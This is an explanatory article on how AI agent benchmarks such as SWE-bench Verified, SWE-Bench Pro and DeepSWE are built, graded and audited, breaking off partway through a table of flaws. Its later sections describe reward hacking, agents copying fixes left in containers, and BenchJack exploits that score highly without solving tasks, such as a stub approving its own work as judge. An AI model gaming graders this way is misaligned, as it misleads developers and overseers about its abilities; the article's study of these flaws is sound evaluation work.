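# How AI agent benchmarks are built, and how well they resist gaming

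## What an agent benchmark is and what its score claims

An agent benchmark is a standard test for AI agents. An agent here is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It takes an action, such as opening a file or running a command, receives the result, and acts again until it finishes or reaches a limit. The benchmark consists of a set of tasks, a working environment for each, and a procedure for scoring the agent's work, most often as the percentage of tasks solved. Current benchmarks cover software repair, web research, command-line work, scientific problems, and many other areas.

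Developers publish these scores when they release new models, and some also use them to assess how dangerous a model is. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) lists one agent benchmark among the evaluations the company uses to track the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. A score that is too high can therefore make a weak system look strong, and one that is too low can lead developers to miss a dangerous ability.

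### The parts of a benchmark

The older kind of test, the static suite, is a fixed set of questions. The model answers each question once, and a script checks each answer against a stored one. Little can go wrong beyond a bad question, a wrong answer key, or answers that were in the model's training data.

Agent benchmarks have more parts. The task is the instruction and the criteria for success. The environment is where the agent works, such as a folder of code, a simulated shop, a website or a whole virtual computer. The tools are the actions the agent can take. The harness is the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, limits and environment. The grader, which may be a set of tests, a script, another model or a person, turns the agent's result into a score. Most harnesses also store a trace, the record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results during one run.

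An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness, and the harness can make a large difference. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of a well-known programming benchmark, OpenAI found that GPT-4's scores ranged from 2.7% with an early harness built around file retrieval to 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. The main leaderboard for the benchmark's Verified subset therefore ranks whole systems, and SWE-bench keeps a separate "Bash Only" listing for comparing the language models themselves.

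### One task from start to finish

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of 2,294 programming tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers keep and discuss code. Each task pairs an "issue", which is a public bug report or request, with the "pull request" that resolved it. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers can merge.

The task django__django-11099 concerns Django, a Python framework for building websites. Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that Django checked new usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which was meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames that ended with one. Grosse suggested using `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z` instead. The contributor who wrote the fix found that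 `^` and `\A` behave the same way here and kept `^`, so the merged change replaces `$` with `\Z` on two lines of one file.

An agent attempting the task receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood just before the fix, but not the tests. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) describes two agents' runs. One agent first searched a directory that did not exist, then found the file and changed both lines. Two of its test scripts crashed because they lacked Django's settings. A third tried the new patterns directly and worked, and the agent then submitted its fix. The trace of this two-line repair is almost 99,000 characters long. The other agent confirmed that the old pattern accepted the bad name, made the same edit, and ran Django's authentication tests, all 494 of which passed. Both agents used Grosse's `\A` rather than the maintainers' `^`.

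The grader then resets the repository to the old version, installs it, adds the tests from the original pull request, applies the agent's patch (a file that lists the changed lines) and runs the tests. The result depends on two lists of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, and catch edits that break something else.

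Debian's *test_validators.py*, a copy of Django's test file from the later release 4.2, has examples of both kinds. Two of its tests run the username validators on a series of bad names, including one that ends in a line break, and require an error for each. The old pattern raises no error for the name with the line break, so the tests fail. Another test requires Django to reject the password "godzilla" as too common. That test has nothing to do with usernames, so it should keep passing. A SWE-bench task counts as solved only if every test in both lists passes. There is no partial credit, and a patch that will not apply scores zero.

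The tests check only behaviour, so `\A` and `^` are equally good answers. The first agent never ran Django's own tests and left three stray files behind, but the procedure does not distinguish its run from the more careful one. Partly because of cases like this, Zhu, Jin and colleagues advise benchmark builders in *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* to measure the process as well as the outcome. The issue also already contained a working pattern, so a pass is decent evidence that an agent can find the right place in a large project and carry out a described change, but very little evidence that it can diagnose a bug.

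### Choosing the tasks

Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 11,407 that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran each candidate's tests before and after applying the human fix, and required at least one test to change from fail to pass. They dropped tasks that would not install, and tried to drop those whose tests called functions introduced by the human fix, since nobody could guess the names. Of the 2,294 remaining tasks, 850 come from Django. The median task has one test that changes from fail to pass and 51 that pass both before and after the fix.

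This method is appealing because it is largely automated and uses real problems. Its weakness is that maintainers wrote the tests to check their own fix, after a discussion they had all read, and not to grade someone else's.

Claude 2, the best model in the original experiments, solved only 1.96% of the tasks. It wasn't run as an agent; a search program put likely files into the prompt, and the model wrote its patch in one go. OpenAI came to suspect that the tasks were also holding scores down. In one task, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the agent is given a report that a setting called `copy` has no effect. The test passes only if the patched code gives a deprecation warning in the exact wording that the maintainers had settled on in a conversation the agent never sees.

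OpenAI therefore asked 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers per task. Each reviewer rated, from 0 to 3, how vague the issue text was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded any task that even one reviewer marked 2 or 3 on either question, accepting that this strict rule would also discard some sound tasks. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in total for these and other faults. To make SWE-bench Verified, it took as many of the long tasks as it could from the remainder, then added others at random to reach 500. Even so, the reviewers estimated that only 45 of the 500 would take an experienced developer more than an hour, and that 196 would take less than fifteen minutes.

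GPT-4o solved 16% of the original set with the best available harness and 33.2% of Verified. Some of that gain could reflect easier tasks in Verified, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if impossible tasks had been lowering the average.

The review was one-sided, however, because both of its formal questions were about unfairness to the agent. Reviewers could report a test so weak that a wrong solution would pass only in a free-text box for other problems. Verified corrected scores that were too low, but only partly, as a later audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found. Scores have since risen close to the maximum, and Steel.dev's leaderboard lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 96.0%.

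### Ways of grading

Programming benchmarks usually use test suites like SWE-bench's, because running them takes little compute and they can accept any solution that behaves correctly. The typical problem is that the tests don't fully match the task. The scikit-learn test rejected correct work. A thin test can also accept incorrect work, because it covers only the cases its author thought of.

When a task changes something in the world, or in a simulation of it, a grader can inspect the final state. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say it has booked the flight, but the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database. The weakness is that someone has to decide in advance which parts of the state to inspect. A check that looks only for the right booking will pass an agent that also cancels another passenger's.

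String matching compares the agent's answer with a stored answer. It suits questions with one short answer, such as a date or a name, but fails when a correct answer can take several forms. An exact comparison with the maintainers' patch would have rejected the patches from both agents that repaired Django's username check.

Longer products, such as a research report, have no answer key of that kind, and many benchmarks use a model judge, a second language model with grading instructions, to score them. Such a judge can reward confident wording or a pleasing layout instead of substance. Zhu and colleagues tell builders to test the judge's accuracy in a way that others can repeat. OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, instead uses trained human reviewers who assess each product as a whole, which OpenAI calls resource-intensive. Human reviewers also miss things, which is why the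 Verified review put three of them on every task.

### From fixed questions to live evaluation

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, describe the entire measuring procedure, which they call the benchmark's protocol, as a set of four parts:

*P* = {*E*, *I*, *S*, *V*}

*E* is the environment. *I* is the information flow, meaning what the agent can find out and when. *S* is the scoring function, which assigns credit. *V* is verification, the evidence that the agent earned the credit by using the ability being tested. In the Django task, *E* is the old version of the repository with its software installed. *I* gives the agent the issue and the code but not the tests. *S* is the rule that every listed test must pass.

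*V* is the part SWE-bench had least of, because its grader examines the patch and not how the model produced it. Jimenez and colleagues did compare scores on tasks from before and after the start of 2023, reasoning that a model that had memorised newer versions of the code would do better on the older tasks. Most models showed little difference, but every score was below 5%, so the comparison could hardly have detected much.

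Shao and colleagues sort benchmarks into five stages of growing realism. The stages are not a strict chronology, and one benchmark can combine several.

| Stage | What it adds | Route to an unearned score | Suggested checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | Repeatable comparison of models | Memorised or recovered answers | Contamination tests, replacement of questions |
| Emulator | Scripted interaction, open-ended behaviour | Steering the simulator or the judge | Robustness tests for the judge, a second simulator |
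| Sandbox | Controlled environment with tools and feedback | Inferring the rules that generate the tasks | Hidden and randomised parameters |
| Container | Real repositories and system state | Answers or grading files within the agent's reach | Isolation of those files, study of traces |
| Live evaluation | Changing tasks, repeated feedback | Reconstructing hidden targets from the feedback | Delayed scores, restricted feedback |

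The username bug shows how the routes accumulate. As a static question (which pattern rejects a final line break?), its one weak point is that a model may remember the answer. If the agent instead has to advise a simulated user and a judge model rates the conversation, a fluent wrong explanation might earn a good rating. A sandbox could generate usernames and report which ones the agent's code handled properly, but if every bad name happens to be twelve characters long, code that rejects names of that length will look perfect. A container with a real copy of the project may also contain the project's later history, including the fix. If the agent can submit as often as it likes and learns each time which tests failed, the content of the hidden tests will gradually leak.

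Each of these faults comes with a feature that was added for a good reason. Realistic work requires the agent to see and change more, and anything it can see or change that affects the score becomes, in practice, part of the task. Fixing the faults can therefore also make the tasks less realistic. Working programmers consult a project's history and search the web, so a test in a sealed container is harder to game but less like their job. For browsing tasks, Zhu and colleagues recommend using saved copies of websites "if possible", which ensures that every agent sees the same pages but doesn't test how an agent copes when a page changes.

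### Validity, contamination and gaming

Treating a score as evidence of an ability requires several assumptions. Zhu and colleagues define task validity to mean that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to test. Outcome validity means that the grader returns "solved" exactly when the agent solved the task. Shao and colleagues add protocol validity, which means that the test procedure as a whole doesn't let an agent get a high score without the intended ability.

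The scikit-learn task violates outcome validity because a sensible repair with the wrong warning text counts as a failure. (If we treat the warning text as part of the task, task validity fails instead, because programming skill can't reveal the wording.) Whether the Django task is valid depends on what its score is claimed to show. It is a reasonable test of whether agents can act on a bug report, but a poor test of diagnosis. Protocol validity can fail even when the task and grader are both sound. If an agent copies the maintainers' fix, the patch is correct and the tests rightly pass it, but the pass is no evidence that the agent can repair software. Protocol validity overlaps with the "only if" in task validity, but it directs reviewers to the task's surroundings, where they can find faults that a review of task texts and tests would miss.

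Copying of this kind has two sources. The first is training contamination, which means that a benchmark's tasks or answers were in the model's training data. OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, only the identifier django__django-11099 and asked for the task's text and reference patch. The model returned the substance of the issue and reproduced the patch line for line. The patch used the maintainers' `^` instead of the `\A` that the issue recommends and that both agents in the traces used, which suggests that the model remembered the merged fix rather than working out a solution.

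Run-time contamination means the agent finds the answer during the test, in its files or on the internet. The answer can be easy to find. SWE-bench's documentation lists the reference patch among the public fields of every task, with a request not to look at it while solving the task.

To limit run-time contamination, a builder can restrict the network and clear the workspace of anything that gives the solution away. Neither step helps if the model learned the answer in training. Builders can address that with live benchmarks, which regularly add tasks newer than the models they test, or with hidden test sets, whose tasks the organisers withhold from competitors and use only for scoring. SWE-bench Verified has no hidden test set in this sense, because anyone can download its tests, although the agent can't see them during a run.

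Gaming means raising a benchmark score without improving the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. When the model itself does this, by satisfying the grader without doing the intended task, it is usually called reward hacking. Gaming doesn't have to break a rule. Shao and colleagues point out that ordinary searching, caching and file access can be fully compliant and still spoil the measurement. An agent can also get an unearned score without gaming, for example when a faulty grader gives full marks to an empty submission that wasn't an attempt to exploit it.

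Developers can also game a benchmark by training a model on tasks that closely resemble the benchmark's, fitting the harness to the benchmark's quirks, or running many configurations and publishing the best result. Gaming is hard to separate from real improvement because a better harness often makes a system more useful in practice. A harness change counts as gaming when the improvement disappears outside the benchmark.

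Choices made in good faith can also make scores hard to compare. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* evaluations use 484 of the 500 tasks, those it could validate on its own computers. The 16 omitted tasks make up 3.2% of the set, while the leading models on Steel.dev's list are half a point apart.

HackDetect, the auditing method of Shao and colleagues, searches traces for the evidence that reward hacking tends to leave. But traces don't show how many harnesses a developer tried before publishing a score.

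## Expert checks of tasks and graders

Reviewers find many benchmark faults only by comparing each task's instructions with what its grader requires. OpenAI did this for SWE-bench in 2024, before it released the Verified subset. Reviewers who have since rechecked finished benchmarks have found that a single screening misses many faults. Some of these raise scores, and others lower them.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

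The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, turns task validity and outcome validity into items that a reviewer can mark as met or not met. Ten items concern the task and its environment, such as whether the builders cleared away leftovers from earlier runs, kept the answers out of the agent's reach, and wrote a program that solves the tasks to prove they are solvable. Twenty concern grading, and a benchmark has to meet only those that apply to its grading methods. For example, if a grader searches the agent's reply for a stored phrase, an agent shouldn't be able to pass by listing every possible answer. Another 13 cover reporting, such as whether the builders published the uncertainty of their results and the score of a trivial agent.

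Zhu and colleagues applied the list to ten benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, met every item on tasks and grading. The team also measured how several of the faults affected scores.

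| Benchmark | The agent's work | Fault | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Serving simulated airline customers | On impossible requests, doing nothing counts as success | A do-nothing agent scores 38% |
| KernelBench | Writing code for graphics chips | Test inputs differ in their values but never in shape or memory layout | Correctness 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Using simulated websites | Loose phrase matching, and a model judge that accepts empty replies | Scores 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
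| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming jobs | Agents have access to the test files | 100% is possible with no task solved |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Operating a computer | Live websites have changed since the benchmark's release | One agent's score 28 points too low |

The τ-bench fault comes from tasks that sensibly test whether the agent refuses requests the airline's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The grader compares the final state of the database with the expected one. A proper refusal leaves the database unchanged, but so does an agent that never replies. An agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks, while one built on GPT-4o scored 35%. A capable agent passes the same tasks by refusing, so the fault doesn't make every airline score 38 points too high. But the scale effectively starts at 38% instead of zero, which is why the checklist includes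 reporting a trivial agent's score.

OSWorld has the opposite kind of error. Its graders locate parts of a web page by their labels in the page's code, and 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks stopped working when the sites changed their layout, addresses or functions. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered the Chrome score of UI-TARS, then the leading open-source agent on the benchmark, by 28 percentage points. That is the largest drop the fault could cause for any agent, since 13 is 28% of 46. Weaker agents lose less because they would have failed some of those tasks anyway.

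Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, in which agents attack web applications with known security holes. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and works out its contents from the delay. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log, so it gave credit even when the command never ran. That mistake alone had inflated scores by 32.5 points. Trial runs revealed another fault when agents passed one kind of attack suspiciously often. They could contact the target server directly, without going through the application they were supposed to attack. Altogether, the revision reduced the overestimate by 33 points.

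A checklist mark is only as reliable as the inspection behind it. Zhu and colleagues marked SWE-bench Verified's tasks as solvable because each came from a real issue with a real fix. But the maintainers' fix shows only that a passing solution exists, not that a programmer who has read only the issue could write one. OpenAI's next review found dozens of tasks where a programmer probably couldn't.

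### Flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers concluded that 59.4% of the tasks had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. In 18.8%, they checked behaviour that the issue never mentioned, and a further 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

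One of the narrow cases comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can draw diagrams of it. A user opened an issue asking for the diagrams to include the type hints that programmers write next to their variables. The maintainers put part of the work in a new function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports that function by name. The issue doesn't mention the name, but an agent that adds the feature without a function of that name gets an import error before any test in the file runs. The task still passed both the original SWE-bench filtering and OpenAI's 2024 review.

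The 59.4% figure applies only to the hard subset of 138 tasks, so it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. OpenAI picked those 138 because o3 struggled with them, and tasks whose tests reject correct work are likely to be in such a group. It didn't audit the other 362. Some of those probably have tests that are too weak, since models usually pass tasks with that fault. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) cites a project called SWE-ABS that wrote stronger tests for Verified. These rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from 30 leading systems.

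Aggarwal and Hu looked for overly strict tests in all 500 Verified tasks. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the issue and the tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task as too strict only if both models answered no. To check the method, they tried it on tasks whose status was already fairly clear from human reviews and agents' results. It caught 89% of the overly strict tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. In the full set, it flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. The top 30 systems on the public leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, and 88% of the others.

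That gap could just mean that the flagged tasks are hard. To check, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the disputed requirements and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, and 61% of them passed. A looser test will let more patches through even if the original was fair, so they also had Claude loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. Only 29% of the failed patches passed on those tasks, which is good evidence that strict tests had rejected a lot of correct work. If every newly passing patch were right, each of the 30 systems would gain between 33 and 60 tasks. That is an upper limit, since some patches pass only because the loosened test no longer checks something the issue required.

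The judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 systems had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the systems had solved. As agents improve on any benchmark, they solve more of the sound tasks but still fail the broken ones, so broken tasks make up a growing share of those left unsolved. A developer trying to gain the last few points may therefore be working mostly on broken tasks.

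Scores on Verified have nevertheless risen well above the limit these tasks should have set. If Claude Opus 5's listed score of 96.0% covers all 500 tasks, the model failed 20 and therefore passed at least 62 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers had judged impossible or nearly so. The models may have seen the answers, or the engineers may have been too pessimistic, since a good programmer can often guess what the maintainers would do, such as choosing the name `get_annotation`.

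### Signs of training contamination

OpenAI began to suspect the latter when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added the parameter in about version 4.1. That knowledge gives away part of the answer, though a programmer who keeps up with Django might have it too.

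To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about every task in Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the issue, the reference fix and the tests for each task, and up to 15 turns to vary its approach. A judge model rated how much specific information each reply revealed. For the strongest cases, a second judge model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer itself. All three models reproduced details of some fixes or task descriptions.

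The published examples differ in strength. In the strongest, Gemini copied the username patch line for line when given only the task's identifier. GPT-5.2 had a hint from the title of a Django issue about logins without a username, and it produced the condition that the maintainers had added. OpenAI calls this the exact patch, but the model put the condition too early in the function, before the code that looks for the username under another name. There it would reject valid users on sites that log people in by, for example, email address. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code that the maintainers of Astropy, an astronomy library, had deleted in their fix. Those lines were in Astropy's public code before the fix, and GPT-5's question had already described the change, so the example shows detailed memory of Astropy more than memory of the solution.

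The probes can't be used to calculate how many points contamination added, because OpenAI didn't publish a count of contaminated tasks and a model that can recite a fix under questioning doesn't necessarily use it when working on the task. But remembering even a small part of a fix could matter. When a test depends on one name that the task doesn't state, a model only has to remember that name to have the missing information. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and advised other developers to use SWE-Bench Pro instead.

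### SWE-Bench Pro and its repair

SWE-Bench Pro comes from Scale AI, which also sells evaluation services to AI developers. It has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public. Its builders tried to prevent the problems of the earlier sets. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, human experts turned the original issues and code changes into a problem statement with a list of requirements and, where necessary, added the interface that the code should provide. People also checked the tests for relevance and random failures. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

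In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of those 731 tasks. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents that could read the code and run the tests examined each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. It found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set). In the other, five software engineers judged each task from the problem statement, tests and reference fix before looking at the automated analysis, and found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

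Some of the faults are very small. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the instructions called for one space but the hidden test required two.

The 30% could be too low or too high. The engineers never saw the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the count leaves out any faults in those. But they saw only tasks that were already under suspicion, which may have made them quicker to find fault. They also disagreed with the agents about which faults mattered. The engineers chose tests that let incomplete work pass as the main problem in 9.4% of the public set, while the agents did so in only 4.1%. Agents can pass a broken task because of such tests, and perhaps because of contamination. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 105 of the 249 tasks that the engineers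 rejected.

Scale responded in October 2026 with a revised benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Scale AI and Reflection AI, repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89. That is 66% of the set, about twice OpenAI's estimate of the share of flawed tasks, but it includes changes that don't necessarily indicate a flaw. For 223 tasks, the only specific change was to grading files, often so that a script would run the relevant tests instead of the project's entire test suite. Another 21 tasks had "miscellaneous" changes, which mostly fix no confirmed defect. Without these two groups, 236 tasks remain, or 32%, which is close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two lists don't match task for task.

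The project's last round of auditing also gives some idea of how far to trust automated audits. Language models and a human auditor flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the flags. The engineers rejected the complaint outright for 45 of the tasks. Most often, the rejected complaint was that the instructions gave too much away.

Dan and colleagues repaired most of the unfair tasks by adding the missing requirement to the instructions, and did not loosen tests. They gave each edited instruction to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the fix, and kept the edit only if that engineer's solution passed. In one task, the program had to list the applications on a Mac, and the hidden test required the name "Sample" where a reasonable reading of the instructions gave "Sample.app". No system had solved the original version. After the instructions specified the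 name format, all five systems that tried the task solved it.

This kind of repair makes a task easier, because the agent no longer has to work out what the instructions now state. Some tasks couldn't be repaired this way because their tests depended on the inner workings of the maintainers' code, and stating the requirement would have given away the solution. Dan and colleagues discarded these tasks, along with another 33 whose tests were too weak or checked incidental details. In one of the 33, code for storing and retrieving data passed even though it never stored anything. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version, which suggests that nearly all of them are now fair, but also that the benchmark can no longer separate the best systems.

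### Datacurve's audit and DeepSWE

Two months before OpenAI's July audit, the startup Datacurve checked the verdicts of SWE-Bench Pro's graders directly and came to a harsher conclusion. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that the company had ten model configurations attempt 30 random tasks from the benchmark three times each, for a total of 900 attempts. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem, and it disagreed with the graders on about 32% of the attempts. In 24% of attempts, the graders had rejected a patch that the model considered correct, and in 8.5% they had accepted one that it considered wrong. VentureBeat presents these two figures as the rates at which the graders reject correct work and accept incorrect work, but they appear to be shares of all attempts, since they add up to the total disagreement.

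Datacurve published the audit alongside its own competing benchmark, DeepSWE, on which the same method found disagreement in only 1.4% of attempts. The company has an obvious interest in that result. In the conference talk *DeepSWE*, Datacurve engineer Shi (2026) explains that the company builds training data for coding models and wants a way to show that its data works. The write-up of the talk also notes that a grader can disagree with a judge model without being wrong. If the judge's standard for a correct solution matches Datacurve's, it will tend to agree with graders that Datacurve wrote.

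There are good reasons to expect DeepSWE's graders to be better, though. Its 113 tasks are new, so the tests could not be modelled on existing fixes. Datacurve commissioned the tasks from programmers, many of whom maintain the projects concerned, and asked for tests that check what the code does, regardless of how it is organised. The instructions are about half as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, while the reference solutions add an average of 668 lines, compared with 120 for SWE-Bench Pro.

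Outside evidence partly supports the company. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark that evaluates software tests, needed tasks with reliable graders and used a language model to score candidates for quality. Its threshold kept 110 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks but only 461 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731. It also kept 278 of 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, which, like SWE-Bench Pro, takes its tasks from existing projects, so borrowed tests are not necessarily bad. The claim that DeepSWE's tasks are original has had less outside scrutiny. *Auditing DeepSWE*, an independent review, looked for earlier published versions of one of the 113 tasks and found none.

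DeepSWE needed repairs of its own within weeks. In June, Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) removed tests that failed at random, fixed software dependencies that had changed, and moved grading to a separate container. Most scores changed by a few points, but Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from 28% to 37%.

The choice between the two benchmarks can change how companies rank. The Decoder reports that when the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8. VentureBeat emphasises that models' scores span 70 points on DeepSWE, compared with 30 on SWE-Bench Pro. A wide spread is useful, but it is weak evidence of more accurate grading because harder tasks can also produce one.

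### How grading errors change a score

Suppose an agent truly solves a share *s* of its tasks. The grader wrongly rejects a share *r* of the correct solutions and wrongly accepts a share *a* of the incorrect ones. The agent's passes then consist of the correct solutions that the grader accepts, *s*(1 − *r*), and the incorrect ones that it lets through, (1 − *s*)*a*:

observed score = *s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)*a*

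If *r* = 0.20 and *a* = 0.08, an agent that truly solves 60% of the tasks scores 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.08, or 51.2%. One that solves 70% scores 58.4%. Both scores are too low, and the gap between the agents shrinks from 10 points to 7.2. A tester would need roughly twice as many tasks to tell them apart with the same confidence.

The same grader overrates weak agents. An agent that solves nothing scores 8%, and one that solves 10% scores 15.2%, because a weak agent produces many wrong solutions that the grader might accept and few right ones for it to reject. The two errors cancel out when *s* = *a*/(*a* + *r*), which is about 29% here. Scores are too high below that level and too low above it, and even a perfect agent would score only 80%. As agents improve, a benchmark can therefore go from overstating their abilities when it is new to understating them a year later, without any change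 in its graders.

If Datacurve's figures are shares of all attempts, then *s* × *r* is 24% and (1 − *s*) × *a* is 8.5%. SWE-Bench Pro then understated the tested agents' solve rates by 15.5 points on average, provided the judge was right. The rejection rate *r* would be higher than 24%, because it is a share of correct solutions only. For instance, if the graders had passed half of the attempts, the true solve rate would be 65.5% and *r* would be 37%, according to the judge's verdicts.

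Anyone who knows both error rates can work backwards from a score:

*s* = (observed score − *a*)/(1 − *r* − *a*)

This correction is only safe if the error rates are the same for every agent, and they may well not be. Suppose one agent solves 60% of the tasks in a style close to the maintainers', and the grader rejects only 10% of its correct solutions. Another agent solves 70% in a less familiar style, and the grader rejects 30% of its correct solutions. With *a* still at 0.08, the first scores 57.2% and the second 51.4%, so the weaker agent ranks higher. A model that remembers the maintainers' fixes from training has the same advantage as the first agent. Narrow tests and training contamination therefore distort scores more together than either would alone, because the tests are more likely to reject correct solutions that a model worked out itself than ones it remembered.

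### From weak graders to gaming

An expert who reads a task and its grader can show that a wrong answer would pass, but not how often agents exploit the weakness. An agent could have scored 100% on SWE-Lancer without doing any of the work, but Zhu and colleagues didn't show that any published score came about that way. Their KernelBench figure is more informative because it comes from code that an AI system had produced in an earlier project. Even so, a program that fails on an unusual memory layout may simply contain a mistake, and the grader's result doesn't distinguish a careless agent from one that looked for the gap in the tests.

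Reviewers can also miss a weakness that lies outside the task and its tests. Dan and colleagues recount that the containers for SWE-bench tasks, and then those for SWE-Bench Pro, included later versions of the projects with the fixes in them. Yet Zhu and colleagues gave SWE-bench Verified full marks for keeping the answers out of the agent's reach. An engineer could review every issue and test without noticing the exposed fixes, and identifying the agents that had copied them required reading their traces.

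## Automated attacks on scoring systems

Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench. An adversarial audit extends this idea by using a program to search for the highest score it can get on a benchmark without doing any of the tasks, under the conditions of a normal run. If it succeeds, the benchmark lacks protocol validity. Reviewers can disagree about whether a test is too weak, but they have little room to dispute a flaw that lets a program score 100% without solving any tasks.

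A team at UC Berkeley led by Hao Wang, a doctoral student, published two such audits in 2026. The first, an April blog post, covered eight benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's program scored 100% on five of them, about 100% on a sixth, 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld without solving a single task. On FieldWorkArena, for example, the grader checked that the agent had sent a final message but didn't check its content.

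*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) introduced BenchJack, a system that automates the audit, and applied it to ten benchmarks. SWE-bench, WebArena, OSWorld and Terminal-Bench (a set of command-line tasks) were in both audits, while GAIA and FieldWorkArena were only in the first.

### How BenchJack works

BenchJack guides a coding agent (Claude Code, in the published experiments) through three stages. In the first, reconnaissance, the coding agent reads the benchmark's code to find how an evaluation starts, where grading happens and where the benchmark stores its answers. It lists every task and each point where the grader takes input that a tested agent could have written or changed.

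The coding agent then scans the benchmark for eight kinds of flaw and records where each one is in the code, which tasks it affects and how serious it is. Ordinary code-scanning tools speed this up for flaws with a recognisable pattern, such as a command that runs text as code, but they are little help with errors of logic.

In the last stage, exploit construction, the coding agent writes a program that collects credit without doing the tasks, runs it on the benchmark, and revises it to cover tasks it missed. A script with prepared replies takes the place of the language model. The exploit must start the benchmark the official way and use the benchmark's own agent software or a minimal substitute, and it must not change the benchmark's files before the run begins. It may use only information and actions available to a model during the test. However, BenchJack itself reads the grader's code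 beforehand, which a model under test usually can't do.

At least two of the exploits stretch these rules. In WebArena, the script that stood in for the agent also answered the requests meant for the judge model, and so approved its own work. No tested model could do that, so WebArena's perfect result partly reflects an ability that only the auditors had. The exploit for MLE-bench, a collection of machine-learning contests, reconstructed the hidden answers from downloaded public contest data, although BenchJack's instructions forbid downloading files to cheat. A real agent with internet access could have done the same, so the MLE-bench flaw is genuine.

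### Eight kinds of flaw

Wang and colleagues drew up their list of flaws from earlier incidents of reward hacking.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Design rule that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can change things the grader relies on | Grade outside the agent's container, on a copy of its finished work |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers in its files or online | Keep answers and grading criteria out of the agent's reach |
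| Remote code execution | The grader runs text from the agent as if it were part of its own program | Treat the agent's output strictly as data, in a fixed format |
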